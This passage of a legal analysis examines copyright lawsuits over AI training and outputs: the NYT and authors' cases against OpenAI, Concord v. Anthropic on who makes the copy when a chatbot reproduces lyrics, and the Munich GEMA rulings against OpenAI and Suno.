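The authors also do not seek judgment on OpenAI's outputs, and the publishers are pursuing their output claims only against Microsoft until the court decides whether to punish OpenAI over the logs. A judgment on training could therefore leave Martin's claim over the summary, and the Times's claim over Exhibit J, for a jury. Outputs would still affect that judgment through the question of market harm. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the two California rulings in favour of AI developers do not apply because the claimants there had not shown that a model's outputs competed with their work.

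The United States (2026) sided with OpenAI in a filing on fair use. It warned that misunderstanding the doctrine would hold back scientific and creative progress, and said that its legal arguments apply to both the news and book cases. Authors, librarians, economists and others also filed briefs supporting fair use in the autumn. OpenAI's list of filings and orders, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no decision on the motions for summary judgment.

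## Music publishers against Anthropic and the question of who makes the copy

Universal, Concord, ABKCO and other music publishers sued Anthropic over its Claude models in October 2023. The California case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, now covers the lyrics to 499 songs. The court cannot easily avoid deciding whether the company or the person typing makes the copy when a chatbot reproduces a text, although a judge could decide the pending motions against OpenAI without answering that question.

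The publishers alleged that Claude reproduced their lyrics when users asked for them, and sometimes when users asked for something else. In one of their examples, Claude responded to a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". They also sued over the training and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until trial.

### Anthropic's reply

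Anthropic (2024) opposed the injunction partly by arguing that the publishers had made the copies themselves by prompting Claude. Direct infringement requires what American courts call *volitional conduct*, meaning that the defendant's own act must have caused the copy. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic hits back against Universal's AI copyright infringement lawsuit* quotes two further points from the filing: that the publishers' own expert had described the prompts as "attacks" on Claude, and that Anthropic's terms of service forbid users to request copyrighted material.

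Security researchers use "attack" for almost any test that tries to make a system misbehave, so the word is weak evidence. A plain request for song lyrics is hardly an attack. The terms of service matter more because they help show that Anthropic did not want its model to output the lyrics, but they do not establish who produced the lyrics.

Anthropic also said it had always had safeguards and that any failure would have been a "bug", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. This is hard to reconcile with blaming the user, since a bug is a fault in the product. The bug explanation also matters little to direct infringement, which does not depend on intent.

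Anthropic gave the usual account of training, that Claude learns patterns of language from the lyrics. The publishers later used this account against Anthropic. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that copyright exists to encourage human authors, whereas Claude "just assembles imitations of human expression based on statistical correlations". This argument also weakens their own case, because if Claude draws on correlations across thousands of songs, a new lyric that resembles none of them in particular infringes none of them. The publishers attack such lyrics mainly as unfair competition for songwriters.

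The generation claim is weak, however, for outputs that match existing lyrics. The publishers say that Claude gave verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when their investigators asked for them directly, and that it often named the song. Independent creation is hard to argue when the output includes both the title and the words. Anthropic's defence of these outputs depends mostly on the user's role and on fair use.

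### The safeguards and the rulings of 2025

The parties settled the dispute over future outputs before the judge ruled on it. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its *guardrails*, the measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and to apply them to new models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* reports that Anthropic may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must act. Anthropic admitted no liability.

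Training remained in dispute, and on 25 March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics for it. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes her reasons in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The order would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including future acquisitions, and Anthropic would have had no clear way to tell which works were included. Most of the evidence of harm to the publishers' reputation concerned outputs, which the agreement already dealt with.

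The next day Lee dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was secondarily liable for infringement by Claude's users. The publishers had alleged that users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, but they had not identified any who did. At the hearing they appeared to accept that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their examples. Lee did not decide whether such prompts could count as infringement by a third party. She gave the publishers 30 days to amend their complaint. The direct infringement claim continued because Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss it.

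The publishers responded with evidence about other people's use of Claude. Complete Music Update (2025) reports their claim that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude prompts and outputs over nine days before the lawsuit, or nearly 20,000 a day. The figure does not show how often Claude answered with an existing lyric, because the word could also appear when someone asked for a rhyme for a birthday song.

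In October 2025 Lee let the amended secondary claims proceed. She found it plausible that Anthropic knew of particular infringements because, as Loeb & Loeb explain, its guardrails analysed prompts and outputs and so alerted it when outputs contained lyrics. She also found it plausible that Anthropic profited, since customers paid for each request and again for each output. The ruling gave developers a reason not to monitor their products, because a company that monitors learns more about infringement. In the Copilot case, Judge Tigar thought GitHub's filter was poor evidence that Copilot had reproduced any particular plaintiff's code, whereas Lee used Anthropic's guardrails as evidence of what the company knew.

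Because the user claim makes every prompt relevant, the parties also fought over the publishers' tests. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic spar over meaning of court's discovery ruling* (2025) describes a dispute about outputs that got past the guardrails. Anthropic wanted as much information about a set of 15,000 prompts and outputs as about a sample of five million. The publishers said this would drastically expand the magistrate judge's order.

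### Volitional conduct from Netcom to Aereo

The rule that an internet provider does not directly infringe copyright merely by automatically passing on what its customers send comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Without it, a provider would infringe whenever a customer sent a pirated file through its network, whether or not the provider knew. In that case, a critic of Scientology had posted works by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group, and the internet provider Netcom's computers had automatically stored the posts and passed them on. Judge Ronald Whyte held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it.

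*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) applied the rule to a video recorder. The cable company Cablevision planned a service that would keep customers' recordings on its own computers instead of in a box under the television. A customer would choose a programme, and the system would record it. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished asking an employee to copy something from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. The court also noted that Cablevision chose which channels to carry but did not control what they broadcast, whereas a company offering video on demand selects the programmes.

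*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) concerned a company that gave each subscriber the use of a tiny antenna to watch broadcast television over the internet. The equipment did nothing until a subscriber picked a programme. Six Supreme Court justices still held that Aereo itself performed the programmes to the public, mainly because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover in 1976. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have asked who chose the content. He contrasted a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which decides what to stock.

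The majority did not abolish the volition rule, and it said that a user's role in choosing the content might matter for other kinds of service. The Ninth Circuit, whose law governs *Concord*, held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that the rule had survived. That court treats volition as causation, asking whether the defendant's conduct directly caused the copy.

In *Netcom* a user posted Hubbard's writings, and in *Cartoon Network* television channels sent out the programmes, so in both cases the material came from someone other than the defendant. A language model's developer supplies the material itself by training the model on it, and the publishers base their argument on this difference. They quote a Ninth Circuit test under which a company acts with volition if it exercises control, selects material for storage or transmission, or instigates the copying. They say Anthropic selected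 the lyrics as training data and instigated their distribution to users.

The publishers don't adequately support the step from training to output. Selecting a lyric for a training set is volitional with respect to the copy in the training set, but they make a separate claim for that copy. The copy on the user's screen comes months later, after a request that Anthropic did not choose. The publishers also cite a trial court's statement that automatic steps remain volitional when the defendant designed the software to perform them for its own financial benefit. That reasoning is too broad because it would also cover Cablevision, which designed its recorder for profit.

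The extent to which Anthropic chose the lyrics is partly a question of fact. The company says it collected them along with billions of other works in text from the web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Collecting text this way is closer to Cablevision's choice of channels than to a video service's choice of films. The publishers say Anthropic's internal records show it trained Claude on the lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. If the records do show this, the comparison with video on demand becomes much stronger.

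The timing also differs, because Cablevision's system held no copy of a programme for the customer until the customer pressed the button, whereas a lyric that Claude has memorized is already recoverable before any user asks for it.

### Three prompts

**The lyrics of a named song.** A user who types "Give me the words of 'American Pie'" has chosen the work and given a machine an order, as Cablevision's customers did, so Anthropic can argue that the user selected the content. But the user supplied only a title, and the model supplied the verses. A video-on-demand service is responsible for showing a film even though the viewer picks it, and a court applying that comparison would probably find that Anthropic made the copy. In 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT returned in response to simple requests. Anthropic's position improves if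 Claude refuses and the user has to defeat the safeguards, because the user's persistence then looks much more like the cause.

The user who asked for a song about Buddy Holly's death chose only a subject, which copyright does not protect. That user did not ask for "American Pie" and may not recognize it. The publishers argue that making users directly liable here would punish them for infringements they "never requested and could not control". They are right, and if Anthropic did not make the copy either, the result would be that nobody made it. *Netcom* offers little support for that result, because the critic of Scientology in that case had plainly chosen to post Hubbard's works.

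The generation claim also weakens the user claim here. If Claude composes its own text from learned patterns, as developers say, then the person who asked for something new did not write the old lyric. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argues in a brief supporting Anthropic that the publishers ignore "the millions of users choosing and pushing those buttons". It quotes the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who describes a user who expresses an idea in prompts and keeps going until the system produces the desired result. That fairly describes an artist working with an image generator, but not someone who wanted an original song and got Don McLean's.

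But a theme can be so specific that it amounts to a title. A request for a song about "the day the music died" is close to a request for "American Pie", and an investigator who already knows the song can write such prompts on purpose. A court would have to ask how many other songs could reasonably have fit the request.

When the prompt already contains half of the text, the user made that copy by typing or pasting it. If Claude repeats that half, Anthropic resembles the copy shop. Responsibility for the second half depends on where it came from. Words that were not in the prompt, and that general skill at English would not supply, came from the model, and for those words the case is much like a request by title.

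This test is harder to apply to lyrics than to novels. The first half of a lyric often contains the whole chorus, so a program can finish much of the second half by copying from the prompt. A claimant would need to discount the repeated lines and show that Claude also supplied a verse the user had not typed.

Who typed the prompt also matters, though differently for each kind of claim. A copyright owner does not infringe its own copyright, so if the person who prompts Claude makes the copy, a test by the publishers' agent is not infringement. Anthropic therefore stresses that the publishers' agents prompted many of the outputs. If Anthropic makes the copy, the test is good evidence against Anthropic. The publishers cite cases in which courts accepted an investigator's access to copyrighted material as proof that the defendant had infringed.

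### Secondary liability after Cox v. Sony

Even if a court finds that users make the copies, the provider can still be liable for helping them. US law has two main forms of secondary liability. *Contributory infringement* traditionally meant knowing of an infringement and materially contributing to it, or inducing it. *Vicarious infringement* means profiting directly from an infringement that the defendant had the right and ability to stop. Courts developed it partly in cases about dance halls, whose owners profited from bands that played songs without permission.

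*Cox v. Sony* (2026) greatly narrowed the first form. Sony and other record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing pirated music, and Cox kept serving many of those subscribers. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for about 10,000 works. An appeals court rejected vicarious liability, because Cox had not profited directly from the piracy, but upheld contributory liability. The Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability on 25 March 2026.

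Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can show this intent by proving that the provider actively induced infringement, for example by promoting it, or tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Selling a service to the public while knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly closed off other forms of liability.

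Claude is a general-purpose chatbot that people use to write code and summarize documents, so nobody could plausibly say that Anthropic tailored it to reproducing lyrics. Lee's October 2025 ruling relied on what Anthropic knew through its guardrails, but knowledge alone no longer suffices for contributory liability. The same guardrails are now evidence for Anthropic, since a company that tries to block lyrics is not encouraging users to obtain them. The contributory claims against OpenAI face the same difficulty. A company still risks liability for inducement if it advertises its model's ability to reproduce or imitate protected works, and perhaps if it sells a model fine-tuned on a single author.

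The publishers dropped both secondary claims less than four weeks after the decision. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason, but records that they told Anthropic of the dismissal on 19 April 2026 and that Anthropic declined to agree to it. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic instead asked the judge to rule in its favour on those claims.

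The Supreme Court declined to review vicarious liability in *Cox*, so the publishers could have kept that claim. They also withdrew it from a second lawsuit against Anthropic. Christopher Wieduwilt, who writes about AI and the music business, attributes that withdrawal to *Cox* and gives no other cause. It would have been difficult anyway to prove that customers chose Claude because it supplied lyrics.

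The volition question matters far more now than when Anthropic first raised it. In 2024, a finding that users made the copies would have moved the case from direct to secondary liability, where the publishers had a reasonable argument. Now that *Cox* has been decided and the secondary claims have been withdrawn, the same finding would end the case over outputs.

Two Chinese decisions over Ultraman, the Japanese superhero, show how the question of who makes the copy can depend on who supplied the protected material. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court considered a website that let paying users generate images with another company's model. The site produced images of Ultraman when users asked for them, and the court held that its operator had itself infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It awarded 10,000 yuan and required the operator to block such images, partly because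 the operator had neglected duties of care such as offering a complaints channel and warning its users. The Hangzhou case concerned a platform on which users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models and then shared those models. The court found that users had supplied the infringing material, and held the platform liable for assisting them because it should have known and did not take reasonable steps. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in December 2024. Holding a platform liable for what it should have known is close to the ground of liability since rejected in the United States in *Cox*.

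### The October 2026 hearings

Both sides in *Concord* asked for summary judgment in the spring of 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarizes the publishers' argument that neither the training nor the outputs are fair use. The publishers distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. The remark helps their argument against fair use, but it is not an admission that Anthropic, rather than the user, makes the copy.

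Lee heard the motions on 21 October. She appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use and said "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. She was less patient at a second hearing on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output.

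The publishers' motion divides the outputs into three categories that the law treats differently: lyrics that Claude gave on direct request, lyrics that it gave in reply to other prompts, and "new" lyrics based on the publishers' songs. A complete lyric recited on request is unlikely to be fair use, since it can replace a licensed lyrics site. A mash-up may add enough to qualify, and a wholly new song may not copy protected expression at all. The question of who made the copy divides the outputs differently, because a user who requests a song by title chooses the work, but one who requests lyrics on a theme usually doesn't. Anthropic benefits if the judge considers all of Claude's output together, since most of it has nothing to do with lyrics, while the publishers benefit if the judge sees recited and new lyrics as parts of a single wrong.

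The next ruling came in the publishers' second suit, filed in January 2026. In early November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* puts the amount at stake at $3 billion, which equals the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 per song, for 20,000 songs. Anthropic had asked for only a partial dismissal, so some of the suit presumably continues. For the 499 songs in the first case, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, a page that tracks the briefs, still lists the court's opinion as to be announced.

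## GEMA against OpenAI and Suno in Munich

OpenAI made all three claims of the autocomplete argument in one German lawsuit, and the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) rejected each of them in November 2025. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers, brought the suit. In July 2026 the same chamber of judges ruled for GEMA again, against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs.

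### Nine lyrics and a few simple questions

The OpenAI case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute having trained its models on all nine.

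GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the title of each song and asked for its lyrics. They then asked who wrote the lyrics, or asked for the chorus and the first two verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web.

For five songs, ChatGPT returned so much of the text that the judges had no doubt about the match. For the other four, it got a chorus or part of a verse right and invented much of the rest. In "36 Grad", by the band 2raumwohnung, the matching text was a 25-word chorus. In "Männer", it was the first four lines, 15 words in total.

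OpenAI replied that its models neither store nor copy particular training data. It said their parameters reflect relationships and patterns learned from the whole data set, and that the probabilities of particular word sequences arise only when the model processes a prompt. It described each output as independent and original, generated by the machine in sequence according to probability, and argued that only the user could have made a copy. It also classed almost all of GEMA's examples as *hallucinations*, meaning false or invented output, rather than regurgitation.

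### Why the judges ruled out coincidence

The judges established memorization by comparing the output with the original lyrics, without looking inside the models. They reasoned that this comparison is enough when the parties agree that the text was in the training data, the prompts were simple, and the match is long enough. They found the lyrics too long and complex for the matches to be due to chance, and cited Cooper and Grimmelmann in support.

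OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To support this, OpenAI gave ChatGPT thirteen puzzles with one-word answers and told it to string the answers together. The puzzles included another word for "without breath", the product of six and six, and the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team (Neuer, which is also a form of the German word for "new"). The answers made up lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", two of the songs in the case.

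The judges rightly thought the puzzle example helped GEMA. The puzzles contain the lyrics, one clue per word, as in the toothpick argument, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title.

OpenAI's better objection was that some of GEMA's tests used customised versions of ChatGPT, with an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. The judges replied that the questions were simple, but did not discuss the instruction separately. It may have made ChatGPT more likely to answer, but it contained none of the lyrics.

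The shortest matches need more support than the judges gave them, since 15 and 25 words are well below the usual minimum in extraction research. A rough calculation still supports GEMA's case. On its best passage of an unseen novel, Llama 3.1 70B gave each correct token an average probability of 48 per cent. At that rate, the odds against producing the 15 words of "Männer" (about 20 tokens) would be around 2.5 million to one, and the odds against the 25 words of "36 Grad" around 70 billion to one. The 48 per cent figure comes from another model and another kind of text, and lyrics are more repetitive than novels. "Männer" is the weaker of the two examples, since four of its 15 words are the title.

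GEMA also argued that when a model reproduces memorized text, the probabilities of the correct tokens are often close to 100 per cent, so the randomness in decoding barely affects the output and the chatbot works like a database. The judges made no finding about these probabilities. They noted only that researchers who do not know the training data can measure a model's certainty about its output, and that this certainty is high for memorized text.

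They were wise not to rely on the argument, because it fits badly with GEMA's evidence. GEMA maintained that the models held all nine lyrics complete and unaltered, and that random decoding had introduced the errors. But if every correct token had a probability near 100 per cent, random decoding would almost never pick a wrong one, let alone replace a whole verse of "36 Grad". The invented verses suggest that the models had memorized some choruses much better than the rest of the songs. OpenAI's API can return token probabilities, so the parties had a way to test this.

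The judges nevertheless wrote that the lyrics had passed completely into the parameters, although the outputs do not prove this for the songs with invented verses. That gap does not affect liability, because copying a protected part of a work is enough. In *Infopaq* (2009), a decision the Munich judges cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an extract of eleven words can qualify if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The judges therefore analysed the short passages as literature, and found that the 15 words of "Männer" convey a tension between outward strength and inner fragility in a compact and original way. The invented lines around a passage did not help OpenAI, because the test is whether the original's creative elements remain recognisable, however much the two texts differ overall.

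These findings also ruled out independent creation, which German lawyers call *Doppelschöpfung* ("double creation"). OpenAI argued that courts should not judge machine generation by the standards they apply to two human authors who independently write the same thing. The judges answered that the models had trained on the lyrics, contained them and returned them in reply to simple prompts, so the output was not independent. The court could have reached the same conclusion from the undisputed training and the length of the matching text, without any finding about what the models contain, as access and close similarity were enough in George Harrison's case.

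### Probabilities as a copy

GEMA also claimed that the models themselves were unlawful copies. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a technical device.

OpenAI argued that its models contain no such fixation. It said that with every earlier technology, one could identify the particular data that embodied a work, even if it was scattered in fragments, but that nobody can identify the parameters that hold "Über den Wolken".

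The judges considered this unnecessary. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards much of the original sound, and so is an image file that spreads the information about a picture throughout the file. They left open how memorization works in detail, and thought it irrelevant whether the model is said to store the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, to have parameters that reflect what it has learned. It was enough that the statistical information from training enabled the model to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. In effect, they accepted OpenAI's description of next-token prediction but held that it amounted to copying for these nine lyrics.

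The comparison with an MP3 file is imperfect because a player produces the same song from the file every time, whereas a model needs a suitable prompt and may return something different. The judges replied that German law does not require exact repeatability, and that GEMA had in any case obtained the lyrics again with other simple prompts, including requests for guitar chords.

Some German scholars take a narrower view of reproduction. The judges answered two of their objections directly:

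- **The copy must be identifiable.** Leistner and Antoine rely on decisions of the Court of Justice for a requirement that one can mark off the copy within the model. The judges replied that the main decision concerned the taste of a cheese. The Court of Justice had refused to treat the taste as a work because people experience it differently, and had said nothing about how precisely one must locate a copy of a work that plainly exists.
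- **The copy must be accessible.** Raue doubts that a model contains a copy if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. The judges sided with Pesch and Böhme, who consider the difficulty of access irrelevant, and added that GEMA had needed only a chatbot and a screen.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) makes the broader criticism that the case law "mistakes AI training for copying", as its subtitle puts it. The judges did try to distinguish the two, reasoning that a model that learned only vocabulary, syntax and associations from a song would contain no copy of it. A week earlier, in a case over an image generator, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion from the Munich court about stored copies.

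### The text and data mining exception

As a fallback, OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany adopted as section 44b of its copyright statute. The exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis of patterns, trends and correlations, unless the rights holder has opted out. OpenAI argued that training is this kind of analysis, so the exception must also cover any copies that training leaves in the model.

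The judges divided the life of a model into three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and using it. They agreed with OpenAI that the exception for text and data mining applies to AI and covers the copies a developer makes while preparing the data, which GEMA had not challenged. The analysis itself needs no exception, because copyright does not protect the bare information in a text. The directive covers only copies made for text and data mining, so it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, which serve no further analysis.

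Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the exception did not apply to the training of the model itself. Under the court's narrower reasoning, training that only extracts information remains lawful, but a developer loses the exception's protection where the training also reproduces a work inside the model.

OpenAI had said that it did not design its models to reproduce training data. The judges counted this against the company, replying that, if so, it had not made the copies for analysis at all.

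The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. Authors receive no payment under it because the legislators expected it to cause them minimal harm, and the judges thought that copies inside a commercial model cause much more. Only the developer controls whether a model memorizes a text, so the judges saw no reason to make authors bear that risk.

The judges wrote that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. OpenAI had told them that nobody can fully prevent a model from generating its training data or make it unlearn a particular text. On that evidence, the exception would give developers little protection, so the passage could affect far more than the nine songs in the case.

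Developers cannot tell in advance which works a model will memorize, as the contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* showed. A developer could therefore copy a million books lawfully and discover afterwards that its model infringes the copyright in a few hundred of them. The judges answered that a developer can buy a licence. They mentioned proposals for a new exception that would allow such training and pay authors, but noted that no legislature has enacted one.

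The parties also argued at length about whether GEMA had opted out properly, since it had put its reservation in the legal notice on its website and not in a file that web crawlers read. The judges did not have to decide this. OpenAI also pointed to its non-profit parent to invoke the separate exception for research organisations, but this did not help it. An organisation with commercial aims qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognised public-interest mission, and OpenAI had claimed neither.

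### Why OpenAI answers for the output

The judges analysed responsibility for the output under two rights. One was the right to communicate a work to the public, which covers giving people access to the work, whether or not they use it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users access to lyrics that its own models contained, so it was not a mere intermediary like a platform that hosts other people's uploads.

To decide who made a copy, German courts ask who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*), a concept from criminal law. The copies here were in the memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. The judges held that OpenAI, which had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, did not lose control when a user typed a simple prompt. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats the user of an online radio recorder as the person who makes the recording, much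 as the American court did with Cablevision's video recorder. OpenAI would have had a stronger defence if its role had resembled that of the recorder's provider, but such a provider does not supply the songs.

The judges said that GEMA's prompts dictated no content, but this goes too far, since the prompts named the songs. A better reason to hold OpenAI responsible is that the text came from the model. The judges also accepted that a user who provokes an output might take over control, so defendants in Germany can still argue that the user is responsible when the prompts are like OpenAI's thirteen puzzles.

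GEMA won on direct liability, so it did not need a theory of secondary liability, which offers American claimants little since *Cox v. Sony*.

The court also found OpenAI at fault, which exposes it to damages. The judges held that OpenAI had known about memorization since 2021, when researchers extracted more than 600 verbatim samples of training data from its earlier model GPT-2. OpenAI had helped to confirm the matches, and one of its scientists co-wrote the paper. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to disclose the extent of its use and the revenue from it. The court refused a six-month grace period because OpenAI had received GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and had said that it could train a new model in six months.

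The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' general right of personality by attributing garbled versions of their songs to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In two of the nine examples, ChatGPT had named the performers and not the writers. For the other seven, the judges held that this right mainly protects authors from being credited with somebody else's work, whereas these were altered versions of their own. The altered texts also affected only the writers' professional lives, where the protection is weaker. GEMA had to bear a fifth of the costs.

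### Six songs in a music generator

The second case tested the same reasoning on music, where exact matches are rare. According to LG München I (2026), the dispute concerned "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had copied recordings of them from YouTube by getting around a measure that hides the address of each audio file. It had then trained its generator on the recordings in the United States.

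Suno's generator combines a transformer, which predicts the next token as a language model does, with a diffusion model, which developers train to recognise noise added to recordings and remove it step by step. An audio token represents at most a few hundredths of a second of sound, and turning a recording into tokens deliberately discards some detail.

Suno relied on that loss of detail to argue that its model cannot reconstruct an original recording. The argument would matter more if GEMA had sued over recordings, but it sued over compositions, and a melody remains the same even in a poor recording.

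Suno also calculated that its model's parameters could hold less than one per cent of the training data, and asked why the model would have kept these six songs. But the data set contained millions of complete recordings, so even a tenth of one per cent would be thousands of songs. Famous hits, like popular books, are likely candidates for memorization.

The court barred Suno from copying the works in the United States to train a music generator, and from storing them in Germany as parameters or other data structures inside one. It also barred Suno from communicating them to the German public by offering such a model or an application that uses it, and from reproducing or communicating reworked versions like those in GEMA's examples. The prohibition on storage depends on where the model is, and Suno's provider kept it on servers in Germany to shorten waiting times. A company that kept its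 model elsewhere might avoid that prohibition, but the one on outputs would still apply.

In the Suno case, the judges relied on the broad right of communication to the public. They rejected the claim that Suno infringed the narrower right of making works available to the public, which covers access on demand, although they had accepted a similar claim against OpenAI. A summary by the law firm CMS incorrectly says that Suno infringed the narrower right.

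### How GEMA proved similarity in music

Melodies can't be compared by counting matching words. On 9 March 2026, the judges played all the originals and all the generated songs in court and heard a witness. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that their 143-page judgment includes their own musicological analysis. Under German law, an altered version infringes if the original's protected elements remain recognisable in it. The court rejected Suno's argument that its outputs were different enough from the originals to count as free adaptations.

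Suno's strongest objection was to the prompts. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered 338 prompts, each containing a song's complete original lyrics, its title and a musical style. The generator produces two recordings for each prompt.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Prompts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
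| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

GEMA gave the court the most striking recording of each song, though it said that the others infringed too. For "Mambo No. 5" and "Rasputin", it had so few recordings to choose from that a close match is unlikely to be luck. For "Atemlos", it chose one of 352 recordings, and the closest of several hundred attempts to set the same words in the same style could resemble the original somewhat by chance. How much this selection matters depends on how close the match is.

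Suno also argued that lyrics determine much of a tune, because the number of syllables and the stresses fix its rhythm and shape its melody. GEMA conceded only that lyrics influence the stress. Many hymns share a metre but have quite different tunes, so the words narrow the range of possible melodies but cannot dictate one. Researchers could help test Suno's argument with the kind of control they use for books, by giving the generator the lyrics and style of songs released after its training ended and measuring how often it produces the real melody.

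GEMA's prompts supplied the lyrics, but GEMA asserted no rights in them, so the claim that the user is responsible for the output depends on who supplied the music. The prompts specified a genre but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* lists the responsibility of the provider, not the user, among the main points of the ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the prompts as "relatively simple", which fits their musical instructions better than their lyrics, since the user pasted in an entire lyric.

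### American law in a German court

Suno had trained its model in the United States, and German courts do not normally rule on conduct there. The judges based their jurisdiction on a statute on collecting societies, which lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. When the government proposed the rule in 1962, it gave the example of a promoter who travels from town to town and infringes in each. The judges read it as also covering a company that infringes in two countries. Reed Smith notes that only collecting societies can use this route, so a novelist or a record label could not bring the same claim, and that the dispute must have a link to Germany.

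The judges then applied American law to the training in the United States. Suno relied on fair use and on the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which had treated training as highly transformative. It also argued that outputs requested by GEMA's own representatives could not infringe. According to PPC Land, the court concluded that fair use does not protect the training of a music generator whose outputs reproduce the works it trained on.

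That conclusion is easier to reconcile with the American cases because GEMA, unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, had infringing outputs to show. The music publishers suing Anthropic also draw this distinction. An American judge may still weigh the same evidence differently and does not have to follow the German ruling.

The order may also be hard to enforce where the training takes place. The Munich judges noted that, under international law, a state may enforce judgments only on its own territory or with another state's consent. Suno objected that an American court would grant a permanent injunction only after a four-part test, which includes irreparable harm, and that GEMA had not met it. The judges still issued the prohibition. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) quotes GEMA's claim that the ruling has "global significance" and reports that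 the court has not yet set the amount of damages.

### The appeals

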